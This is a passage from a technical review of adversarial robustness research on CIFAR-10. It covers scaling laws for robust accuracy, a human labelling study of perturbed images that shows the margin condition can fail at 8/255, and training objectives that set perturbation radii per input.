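Suggala and colleagues left open whether image datasets satisfy the margin condition at the budgets researchers normally use. The most direct evidence for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in L∞ comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024). In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, they trained a very robust network, attacked it, and had three people and GPT-4 label the images that fooled it. The attack had made some photographs of one class look like another, so the condition fails at this budget if people decide the true label, though how often it fails is much less certain.

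The study was originally meant to explain why robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 had barely passed 70% while clean accuracy was close to 100%. One possible reason was that the networks and training sets were too small.

### How robust accuracy grows with scale

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a network's loss from its size and the amount of training data. To fit one, Bartoldson and colleagues trained eight networks, with 6 million to 316 million weights, on sets of 5 million to 100 million images. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so they used image generators to make more. They scored the generators by FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is 0 when the two match. The best generator scored 1.65 and the worst 35.54.

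Their main formula is

loss = A/N^0.24 + B/D^0.23 + E

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. A is 6.69, and for perfect imitations B is 9.89 and E is 0.48. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero and only E remains. Imperfect images multiply E by (1 + FID)^0.16, so even the best generator raises it to 0.56.

The loss here is the one that TRADES minimizes. To convert it into accuracy, Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a straight line:

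robust accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × loss

The table applies both formulas to four cases.

| Network and training data | Predicted loss | Predicted robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 366 million weights, 500 million images, FID about 1.7 | 0.696 | 73.6% |
| Unlimited weights and images, FID 1.65 | 0.561 | 83.7% |
| 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, perfect images | 0.494 | 88.7% |
| Unlimited weights and images, perfect images | 0.480 | 89.8% |

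The first row describes the largest network Bartoldson and colleagues trained, which in fact reached 73.71%. The last row is the predicted plateau near 90%. Getting close to it would take an impractical amount of computation. They estimate that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 leading processors of the time. By their formula, the best use of that computation would be to train a network of about 3 trillion weights on about 45 trillion images.

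The plateau is a long extrapolation, because none of their networks got much beyond 74%. The line that converts loss to accuracy also cannot hold everywhere, since it gives more than 100% for any loss below 0.34. A second formula, which treats image quality differently, gives an E of 0.52, which lowers the plateau to 87%.

A third fit, which extends the trend in the lowest loss reached at each level of computation, has no plateau. For images with an FID of 1.76, it predicts a loss of 0.50 at 10²⁵ operations, whereas under the main formula the loss on those images cannot fall below 0.56 with any amount of computation. Bartoldson and colleagues describe the results of the three approaches as similar, which is fair for their advice on how large a network to train, but whether the loss levels off depends on the choice of formula.

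Even a real plateau could be a limit of the method, since all the networks had the same basic design and training objective. It would be evidence against the margin condition only if the data made the remaining errors unavoidable.

### The current record

The largest network reached 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy, beating the previous robust accuracy record of 71.07%. Both robust figures were measured with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The network still ranked first on RobustBench in April 2026. The network of Mądry and colleagues has 44.04% robust accuracy there, and the best entry from 2020 has 65.87%.

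*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) instead gives first place to MeanSparse, a modified version of the same network, which scores 75.28% under AutoAttack. A stronger attack reduces this to 73.10%, and RobustBench ranks networks by the lowest robust accuracy any known attack has produced.

*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) reports a still higher score of 76.63% at 8/255, without adversarial training. The network contains units that behave like coupled oscillators. Because the oscillators start from random states, Habibi and colleagues used a version of AutoAttack for randomized networks, and they do not treat the score as directly comparable with the RobustBench figures.

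Unusual designs can also score much lower under attacks made for them. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, studied another randomized network trained without adversarial examples. Its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 62% under AutoAttack but 11% under their own attacks. Part of the network's design hid the direction in which an attack should move the pixels. Habibi and colleagues averaged their attack over the randomness and ran several tests for this kind of problem, so their result has better support, but 73.71% is still the safer figure to give as the record.

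In the experiments of Yang and colleagues, adversarial training reduced clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 93.8% to 83.5%. The leading network, which is larger and was trained with hundreds of millions of generated images, has since reached 93.68%, with higher robust accuracy as well. Most of the ten-point loss therefore came from the training, as one would expect from a shortage of data, and was not forced by the images themselves.

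Robust networks still lose some clean accuracy. The ordinary network on RobustBench has a clean accuracy of 94.78%, about one point higher than the leading robust network, even though it is smaller and was trained without generated images. The best ordinary classifiers reach 99.5%, nearly six points above the leading robust network. The 98 robust networks that Bunzel examined were on average 12.0 points less accurate than the best ordinary classifier and 7.6 points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design.

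### What people saw in the images that fooled the network

The leading network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test photographs under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team labelled the attacked version of each one, at their own pace over several days. They chose among the ten classes and marked their confidence as low or high. They also labelled the originals, while GPT-4 labelled only the attacked versions.

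Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four viewers gave the original label, or if one gave it with high confidence. They called the remaining 727 images invalid. In 39% of these, the network and most of the viewers had given the same wrong answer. They call these images deceptive, and they call the rest ambiguous because those images show no object clearly.

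| Result under attack | Test photographs | Share of the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Network kept the original label | 7,371 | 73.7% |
| Network fooled, image valid | 1,902 | 19.0% |
| Network fooled, image ambiguous | about 443 | 4.4% |
| Network fooled, image shows a wrong class | about 284 | 2.8% |

Most of the images that fooled the network were therefore still recognizable, and the network was wrong about them. The ambiguous images don't count as changes of class under Tramèr and colleagues' definition of the human margin. The evidence against the margin condition comes from the last row.

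On average, a human viewer labelled 1,675 of the 2,629 attacked images correctly, or 64%. GPT-4 labelled 44% correctly. If people would label the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their accuracy on the full set would be (7,371 + 1,675)/10,000, or about 90.46%.

Only part of this 9.5% error comes from the attack. The viewers' accuracy on the original photographs was about 25 points higher, or roughly 89%, so the average viewer got about 300 of them wrong before any attack. The attack added about 660 errors. These counts are about 3% and 6.6% of the whole test set, respectively.

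### Hard photographs and wrong labels

The 2,629 photographs are a difficult selection because they include the 632 test photographs that the network misclassifies even when unaltered (its clean accuracy is 93.68%). Some may be unclear or mislabeled. If the dataset listed a photograph of a deer as a horse, it would fit the definition of a deceptive image, since both the network and the viewers would answer deer and be marked wrong.

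The rule for invalid images does not exclude such cases, because it is based only on the answers to the attacked version. A stricter rule would also require most viewers to give the original label to the unaltered photograph. The published totals give a rough lower bound on how many invalid images would meet it. Three viewers made about 900 errors on the originals in total, so two or more viewers can have mislabelled at most about 450 originals. Even if all of these were among the 727 invalid images, about 280 invalid images would remain whose originals most viewers labelled correctly. The true number is probably much larger, but this bound does not separate deceptive images from ambiguous ones.

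The examples that Bartoldson and colleagues print beside their originals are clearer evidence. In one, a horse now looks like a dog, and others show features of birds or deer that the originals lack. The condition allows only exceptions of probability zero, which would not turn up in a random test set, so a few real cases are enough to show that it is violated. Even if only a tenth of the deceptive images really changed class, they would make up about 0.3% of the test set.

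The 2.8% figure is only a rough estimate because there were three viewers, all from the team that ran the study. "Most viewers" can mean two people, who may both mistake a blurred cat for a dog. The viewers also knew they were looking at perturbed images, which may have made them doubt what they saw. Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge the small number of viewers and have put some of the images into a public online quiz.

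The true share could also be higher, because AutoAttack searches for images that fool a network, not people. For the 7,371 photographs where it failed, some other change within 8/255 might still alter what people see without changing the network's answer. The MNIST experiments found many such digits by searching for them directly. Viewers never saw perturbed versions of these 7,371 photographs, so the study provides no evidence about their human margins.

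The validity rule is also lenient. A horse image counts as valid if one viewer confidently sees a horse, even when two others confidently see a dog and a majority vote would change its class. On the 1,902 valid images, the average viewer was still wrong 17% of the time.

### Two estimates near 90%

The average human accuracy of 90.46% is very close to the main scaling law's plateau of 89.8%. Bartoldson and colleagues take this as evidence that invalid images prevent networks from reaching perfect robustness. They write that both networks and people must fail on such images, except by chance.

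A network can still succeed there, because the benchmark counts the original label as correct whatever the image now looks like. The certified MNIST network succeeded by this standard on many digits that people read as something else. Because the data margin of the CIFAR-10 sample is about 27/255, a classifier could in principle label every photograph and everything within 8/255 of it correctly by the same standard, including the horse that now looks like a dog.

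Such a classifier would have to recognize the altered horse as a horse while still labelling real dogs as dogs. Learning to do this on new photographs may be very hard, since the visible object is usually the best guide to the label. If networks rely on roughly the same features as people, invalid images could well limit their performance. But human errors alone cannot establish this, because it depends on what networks learn.

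The two percentages also measure different things. The scaling law gives a network's accuracy on images made to fool that same network, while the human study tests people on images made to fool one particular network. Gaziv and colleagues found that perturbations from an ordinary network barely affect people, so repeating the calculation with such a network should give a human accuracy close to that on clean photographs. A more robust network might produce images that mislead people more often. The figure of 90.46% therefore depends on the network under attack and is not a fixed human limit for CIFAR-10.

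It also assumes that the viewers would have been right on every image they never saw. If they had been right on 98% of those 7,371 images, the estimate would be 89%. Only about two thirds of the viewers' errors were on invalid images, so invalid images account for about 6.3 points of the 9.5% error. The estimate has so many adjustable assumptions that the match near 90% could easily be a coincidence, especially since the scaling laws also give plateaus of 87% and 84%.

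A better test would repeat the human study on several networks of increasing robustness. If invalid images cause the plateau, their share of the networks' failures should grow as robust accuracy approaches 90%. The share is 28% for the current leader.

### Removing the invalid images

Bartoldson and colleagues propose leaving the 727 photographs out of the benchmark. This would raise the network's score to 7,371/9,273, or 79.49%, and the estimated human accuracy to 96.46%. The task would look closer to solvable, but the network's accuracy relative to the human figure would hardly change, rising from 81.5% to 82.4%.

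The proposal resembles the corrected definition of Suggala and colleagues, which also doesn't count an error when the true label changes. But the new benchmark excludes whole photographs, while the corrected definition excludes only individual perturbations. For example, AutoAttack may have made a horse look like a dog even though another perturbation within 8/255 would have fooled the network and left the horse recognizable. The corrected definition would count that second perturbation as an error. With the 727 photographs left in, the network's robust accuracy under the corrected definition is between 73.71% and 80.98%, assuming that the viewers' judgments are right and AutoAttack missed no errors on the other photographs.

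Removing the 727 photographs also favours the network used to select them. That network failed on all of them, so removing them could only raise its score. An attack on a different network changes the same photographs differently, so it may leave some of the 727 readable and make others that are still in the benchmark unreadable. A fair comparison would need new human labels for each network, which would be slow and expensive for a public ranking.

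Bartoldson and colleagues would prefer attacks that produce only valid images. This requires a program that can predict, during the attack, whether people would still see the original class. GPT-4 was a poor substitute for human viewers on these images, and Reznik and colleagues found weaknesses in robust classifiers when they compared them with people. An attack could also exploit the program's mistakes, just as it exploits the network's.

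Removing images from the test set does not change how the network is trained. In one of Bartoldson and colleagues' examples, the weaker attack they use during training turns a photograph of a horse into an image that could be a horse or a dog, but the standard objective still trains the network to answer "horse". They suggest removing such images from training too, but did not measure how common these images are or how much they affect the trained network.

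### Support and disagreement since 2024

Later work has cited the human study more often than it has tested its findings. For example, *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) repeats, as background to other experiments, that performance plateaus near 90% and that invalid images partly explain this.

*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* provides some independent evidence from CIFAR-100. It describes a lecture in November 2024 at which the audience saw two images perturbed within 8/255 and picked labels from a short list of classes. Most people called a house a road and a sea a mountain, as the network had. The images were chosen as striking examples, and a short list makes it easier for people to agree with the network. The two images are plausible cases at the benchmark budget, but they don't show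 how common such cases are.

Zhang and colleagues attacked the same type of network and inspected the results themselves. In some images they could clearly recognize the new class, such as a cat that had become a dog. In others the perturbation had no visible meaning. This mixture is consistent with the study of the leading network, where a minority of the successful attacks also changed what people saw.

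Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, put much more weight on the failures of networks. They studied all the images that a network assigns to a given class with more than 90% confidence, and estimated the number of independent directions in which those images vary. The number was about 10 for real CIFAR-10 photographs of one class. It was about 3,060 for an ordinary network, almost the full 3,072 dimensions of the image space, and still about 250 for the most robust networks. When they adjusted random noise until a network classified it with high confidence, the result usually still looked like noise. Only the most robust networks sometimes produced a recognizable horse, dog or deer.

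These results show that even the best networks are far from human judgment on images unlike any photograph, but they do not test images within 8/255 of a photograph. Salvatore and colleagues state that the perturbations that fool networks do not fool people, but they showed no images to viewers. Their statement agrees with the human study for most perturbations, since 72% of the images that fooled the leading network in that study were still valid. The disagreement concerns the remaining 28%. To determine how many of those really changed class, researchers would need a larger group of viewers who also label the original photographs.

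## Training objectives without one fixed radius

Attacks within 8/255 changed the class that human viewers saw in some CIFAR-10 photographs. The standard objective still rewards predicting the original label for these altered images, even though that label is now wrong. Other objectives avoid this by setting the permitted perturbations or the target label separately for each input. All of them need a way to determine where the true label changes.

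### A teacher network as the base classifier

The corrected objective of Suggala and colleagues keeps a single budget but drops every perturbation that changes the label given by the base classifier g. Training then minimizes

R(f) + λR_adv(f)

where R_adv is the corrected adversarial risk. This objective does not need the margin condition when g is a Bayes classifier, but the attack needs g's label at every point it tries. Ten attack steps on each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, repeated for 110 passes through the data, would take 55 million human judgments. Suggala and colleagues therefore suggest replacing the person with a "teacher", for example a large network trained on plenty of labelled data from a related domain. They left the algorithm to future work.

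Training with this objective can pass the teacher's mistakes on to the student. The standard risk R(f) pulls the solution towards the Bayes classifier, the adversarial term pulls it towards the teacher, and λ sets the balance. For example, with two equally large Gaussian classes with means ±2 and variance 1, the best threshold is 0 and its standard risk is 2.3%. Suppose the teacher's threshold is 0.5, which gives it a risk of 3.65%, and the adversary's budget is 0.5. A student with its threshold at 0 disagrees with the teacher between 0 and 0.5. The adversary can push inputs from just below 0 into that interval, where the teacher predicts −1 and the student predicts +1. These inputs make up 3.0% of the data, so at λ = 1 the student's total is 5.3%. A student that copies the teacher's threshold has a lower total, 3.65%, despite its higher standard risk. The threshold that minimises the objective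 stays near 0 only for λ below about 0.46.

Choosing a teacher is difficult for photographs. For practically every CIFAR-10 photograph, some perturbation of size at most 8/255 changes an ordinary network's prediction. With such a network as the teacher, the restriction would exempt exactly the perturbations that fool it, many of which also fool other networks. A very robust teacher has the opposite fault of changing its prediction too rarely. The certified MNIST network kept its original prediction on most of the altered digits that people gave a new label.

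### Radii that follow the data

Chowdhury and Urner drop the single budget. Let η be the Bayes classifier that gives empty space the label of the nearer class region, and let B(x) be the largest ball around x on which η gives one label. Their adaptive robust loss is

1 if f(x) ≠ y, or if f changes its answer anywhere in B(x); 0 otherwise

By construction, η predicts the same label throughout B(x), so its adaptive loss equals its standard risk. Every other classifier's adaptive loss is at least as large as its standard risk. Any minimizer of the adaptive loss is therefore a Bayes classifier, even without a margin condition.

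An invented one-dimensional example shows how a fixed budget and the adaptive loss can favor different classifiers. Inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 5, those below 1 belong to class A and the rest to class B, and there is no label noise. The classes touch, so the margin condition fails at every budget. With a fixed budget of 0.6, an adversary can fool the correct classifier on all inputs between 0.4 and 1.6, which is 24% of the data. A classifier that always answers B has an error of 20%. No classifier can do better, because each input in A can be paired with the input in B 1.1 to its right, and an adversary can move both to the same point. Standard adversarial training would therefore label every input B. Under the adaptive loss, the correct classifier scores 0 and the constant one 20%.

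Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*, independently arrived at the same nearest-region classifier but used it with regions that need not be balls. Their region V(x) contains every point that is closer to x than to any part of the other class. The table gives both versions for four inputs of the example, and its last column treats these four as the whole training set.

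| Input | Class | Radius of B(x) | Region V(x) | Radius estimated from the four inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | A | 0.8 | below 0.6 | 0.55 |
| 0.9 | A | 0.1 | below 0.95 | 0.20 |
| 1.3 | B | 0.3 | above 1.15 | 0.20 |
| 4.0 | B | 3.0 | above 2.5 | 1.55 |

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri prove that the nearest-region classifier gives the same answer throughout each V(x) and is as accurate as the Bayes classifier. Their further claim, that no other family of regions can be larger around every input at the same accuracy, is wrong as stated. In the example, the region for every input in B could be all the points above 1, and the region for every input in A all the points below 1. Every region would then be larger, and the correct classifier would still meet the requirement.

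### Estimating the radius from a sample

Nobody knows the class regions of real data, so Chowdhury and Urner estimate each radius from the training set. They measure the distance from each training input x to the nearest one with a different label and multiply it by a constant c. If c is at most 1/2, the balls around differently labelled inputs cannot overlap. They then draw random points from each ball, give them the label of the ball's centre and add them to the training data.

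The estimated radius can be too large. In the example, no training input lies between 0.9 and 1.3, so the ball around 0.9 reaches 1.1 and crosses the true boundary at 1. More data would correct this error but would worsen the one caused by label noise. In the two squares of noisy data, every point gets a close neighbour with the rarer label as the data grow, and the estimated radii shrink towards zero even though the margin condition holds up to a budget of 1. Chowdhury and Urner therefore assume noise-free labels when they prove that a nearest-neighbour classifier trained on the enlarged data still approaches zero error.

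The experiments with adaptive radii used small networks and simple data. On interleaved sine curves, the error was 10.4% without added points, 7.1% with the best fixed radius and 3.8% with adaptive radii. On a medical dataset about immunotherapy, the errors were 18.5%, 11.1% and 7.4%, in the same order, but these percentages match only five, three and two mistakes on 27 patients. The experiments used c = 2/3, which allows balls of different classes to overlap.

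Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri ask which classical methods approach the nearest-region classifier as the data grow, without adding points. A vote among the k nearest neighbours does, provided that k grows faster than the logarithm of the number of examples n but more slowly than n itself. For ordinary accuracy, k may grow as slowly as one likes. Here it must grow faster because the vote must be right everywhere in a region, and with many places where it could go wrong by chance, a slowly growing k leaves some errors. In a simulation with 20% label noise, a suitable kernel classifier (a vote weighted by distance) approached the best possible accuracy of 80%, even when each prediction had to hold throughout a shrunken version of V(x). Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri acknowledge that one cannot compute these regions for real data.

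On photographs, the more basic problem is that the estimated radius can be large enough to change how people label an image. Differently labelled CIFAR-10 training images are at least 0.212 apart in L∞, so c = 1/2 would give every image a radius of at least 0.106, more than three times the benchmark budget. Sharif and colleagues reduced people's accuracy to 36% with smaller changes, of 0.1. Radii based on distances between images repair a failed data margin, but they can worsen the conflict with human labels.

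### Enlarging the network's own margins

Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, set each radius by the distance d(x) from a training image to the network's own decision boundary. Unlike the data margin and the human margin, d(x) describes the network and changes during training. Max-margin adversarial training minimizes

Σ max(0, d_max − d(x)) + β Σ loss(f(x), y)

where the first sum runs over the images that the network classifies correctly and the second over the rest. An image stops contributing once its distance reaches d_max.

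To enlarge the margin d(x), max-margin training first runs an ordinary attack and then searches along the direction it found for the point where the prediction changes. Lowering the loss at that point moves the boundary away from x. Standard adversarial training uses a fixed budget ε, and if ε is larger than d(x), lowering the loss at distance ε can leave the boundary where it is or even bring it closer. In an L2 experiment on CIFAR-10, 37.8% of the training images had margins below 0.05 after standard adversarial training, compared with 20.4% after max-margin training.

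The accuracies below are from 2018 and are well below those of today's leading network.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, 8/255 | Robust accuracy, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial, ε = 8/255 | 85.1% | 46.5% | 12.3% |
| Standard adversarial, ε = 16/255 | 68.9% | 46.1% | 22.7% |
| Standard adversarial, ε = 24/255 | 10.9% | 10.3% | 10.0% |
| Max-margin, d_max = 12/255 | 88.6% | 43.4% | 11.5% |
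| Max-margin, d_max = 32/255 | 84.4% | 47.2% | 18.9% |
| TRADES | 84.9% | 52.9% | 18.2% |

The main gain is stability. Standard adversarial training fell to chance accuracy at 24/255, while max-margin training with a limit of 32/255 lost little clean accuracy. Ding and colleagues also found that a simpler change, raising the fixed budget gradually from zero to 24/255, reversed some of the collapse and brought clean accuracy back to 58.4%. At the benchmark budget, TRADES did better than any of the max-margin networks.

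This objective does not account for what people see. Where images of two classes are close together, training pushes the boundary away from both, which keeps it between them. In the wide gaps between photographs, the method can push the boundary past the point where a person would change the label, just as a fixed budget can. In *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023) later proposed measuring how fast the boundary moves relative to each training image, because it was unclear whether existing methods enlarge the margins of vulnerable images.

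### Helper examples against excessive margins

Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022), in *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-Off*, try to keep the decision boundary from moving too far. They found that adversarial training enlarges the margin in some adversarial directions more than robustness requires, and they attribute part of the lost clean accuracy to this. *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* (2022) adds that more examples get excessive margins when the training budget is larger.

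Their remedy adds a third term to the TRADES objective. As *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022) describes it, the program takes the perturbation δ that the attack has found and doubles it to make a "helper" example. For one training image, the loss has the form

loss(f(x), y) + β · D(f(x), f(x + δ)) + γ · loss(f(x + 2δ), ỹ)

where D measures the difference between two outputs and ỹ is a label obtained with a network trained only on clean images. This label is deliberately wrong. The network has to keep its answer as far as x + δ but is encouraged to change it by x + 2δ, which limits the margin in that direction to about twice the budget.

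Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli report a notable gain in clean accuracy with no loss of robustness. Hameed and Buesser (2022), in *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting*, found the same kind of gain when they added helper examples to methods that stop robust accuracy from falling late in training. An ordinary network stands in for the true boundary, but its own boundary lies much too close to most photographs. A cat usually still looks like a cat after a doubled perturbation of 16/255, yet the helper term still trains the model to give a different answer.

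### Oracle-aligned training at 16/255

*Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (Addepalli, Jain and colleagues, 2022) directly addresses perturbations that change the label a person would give. At a radius of 16/255, some perturbed CIFAR-10 images look unchanged to people, while others begin to resemble another class. One example is a frog that looks partly like a deer, which standard adversarial training still labels "frog". Raising the training radius from 8/255 to 16/255 reduced the clean accuracy of standard adversarial training from 81.1% to 64.9%.

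Ideally, a network would keep its prediction when a perturbation preserves the human label (the "oracle" label) and switch to the new label when a perturbation changes it. Asking people for labels during training is too expensive, so Addepalli and colleagues use two kinds of attack, one that they expect to preserve the human label and one that they expect to change it. They gradually raise the perturbation budget during training. The network trains in the usual way up to 12/255, and beyond that, training alternates between the two attacks.

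One is an ordinary attack on the network itself. Because perturbations of a robust network tend to look like the target class, Addepalli and colleagues treat the network's own answer as a rough guide to the human one. In place of the original label, the target becomes a mixture:

α · f(x) + (1 − α) · f(x + δ′)

where δ′ is a perturbation at least as large as the training budget. Suppose the network gives "frog" a probability of 0.9 on the clean image and 0.3 on the perturbed one. With α = 1/2, the target is 0.6, so the network may become less certain as the frog turns into a deer.

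The other attack is meant to leave the class intact. It maximizes

loss(f(x + δ), y) − λ · LPIPS(x, x + δ)

where LPIPS measures how different two images look by comparing their representations inside a network. Versions based on an ordinary network could not separate the perturbations that change the class from those that don't, so the program uses an average of the weights of the robust network in training.

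AWP, the baseline in the table, is a version of TRADES that also perturbs the network's weights. The attacks in the fourth column don't use gradients, and Addepalli and colleagues chose them because they usually leave the original class visible.

| Network and training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, 8/255 | Gradient-free attacks, 16/255 | AutoAttack, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, AWP | 80.5% | 49.9% | 27.2% | 19.2% |
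| ResNet-18, oracle-aligned | 80.2% | 50.9% | 29.6% | 22.1% |
| WideResNet-34-10, AWP | 85.4% | 56.2% | 30.9% | 23.1% |
| WideResNet-34-10, oracle-aligned | 85.3% | 58.0% | 35.3% | 26.6% |

These were good results for 2022 among networks trained without extra images. Compared with standard adversarial training at 16/255, the smaller oracle-aligned network had 15 points more clean accuracy and almost the same accuracy under one gradient-free attack (31.2% against 32.3%). But little of that advantage came from the alignment. When Addepalli and colleagues removed both the mixed targets and the LPIPS term, clean accuracy fell by only three points, to 77.2%, and accuracy under the gradient-free attack rose slightly, to 32.0%. The other 12 points must come from the rest of the training method, such as the rising budget, the weight perturbation and the TRADES loss.

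Treating every perturbation up to 12/255 as harmless is also doubtful, because Bartoldson and colleagues found changes of class within 8/255. Addepalli and colleagues themselves observed that low-contrast photographs change class under smaller perturbations than high-contrast ones. Their method improved most over AWP on high-contrast photographs, where large perturbations are more often harmless.

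### Work since 2025

Fixed budgets are still the usual choice. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025), which studies the same loss of clean accuracy, trains at 8/255 in L∞ and about 0.5 in L2, and calls these settings common. Larger budgets also still lower clean accuracy. With the fast training method of *SORA* (2026), clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 87.9% at a training budget of 4/255 to 79.9% at 8/255 and 67.7% at 16/255.

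*Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) varies the perturbation budget from image to image. It ranks the images in a batch by how confident the network being trained is in its predictions, then sets each image's budget by rank, with 8/255 as the base value.

### Borrowed boundaries and moving yardsticks

The main weakness of the practical methods is that they all rely on a network's predictions. If the network is confidently wrong about an image, the radius or target it produces for that image will be wrong too. Distances between images don't depend on the network's predictions, but for photographs they allow radii large enough that people see something else in the perturbed image. Human judgments would settle the matter, but nobody could collect them for every step of every attack.

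Varying radii also make networks hard to compare. If each network sets its own radii, their robust accuracies come from different tests. Radii taken from the data are the same for every network but change with the dataset. In the one-dimensional example, one new training input at 1.05 would cut the estimated radius at 0.9 from 0.20 to 0.075. A classifier with a good adaptive score can also still be vulnerable to attack. In the same example, the correct classifier has an adaptive loss of zero, but an attacker who can move inputs by 0.6 can change its answer on 24% of them. Whether that matters depends on whether the moved input now belongs to the other class or has only been made to look as if it does.

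The average distance to the decision boundary depends heavily on how many easy and hard images a test set contains. *Towards an intrinsic definition of robustness for a classifier* (Giraudon, Gripon and colleagues, 2020) therefore divides each distance by a measure of how easy the image is for the network, computed from the network's loss. In logistic regression with two classes, this ratio is the same for every correctly classified input, which removes the dependence on the sample. But doubling all the weights of such a classifier, including the constant term, halves the ratio without changing any prediction or distance.

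### The case for a small fixed radius

A fixed radius avoids these complications. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the norm and the radius "part of the robustness specification". Anyone can apply the same specification to any network, test the network against new attacks years later, or try to prove that it meets the specification. Addepalli and colleagues explain that budgets are conventionally small because nobody has to ask whether the label is still right if a change is too small to notice.

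Theory also supports small radii, because Chowdhury and Urner's bound on the lost accuracy and Morris and colleagues' bound on the boundary's displacement both shrink with the radius. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) extends the question to finite data by comparing the best rates at which clean error and error under attack can fall as the number of examples grows. For a small enough radius, limiting the clean error does not slow the fall in error under attack. Over a range of larger radii, no classifier can achieve both best rates.

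A fixed radius is also easy to correct. Researchers can show people the perturbed images, as Bartoldson and colleagues did at 8/255, and choose a smaller radius if people see too many of them as a different class. But the specification then covers fewer of the harmless perturbations. In the 2018 experiments, the standard network trained at 8/255 classified 46.5% of test images correctly under attacks of that size and 12.3% under attacks twice as large, although many photographs still look the same to people at 16/255.
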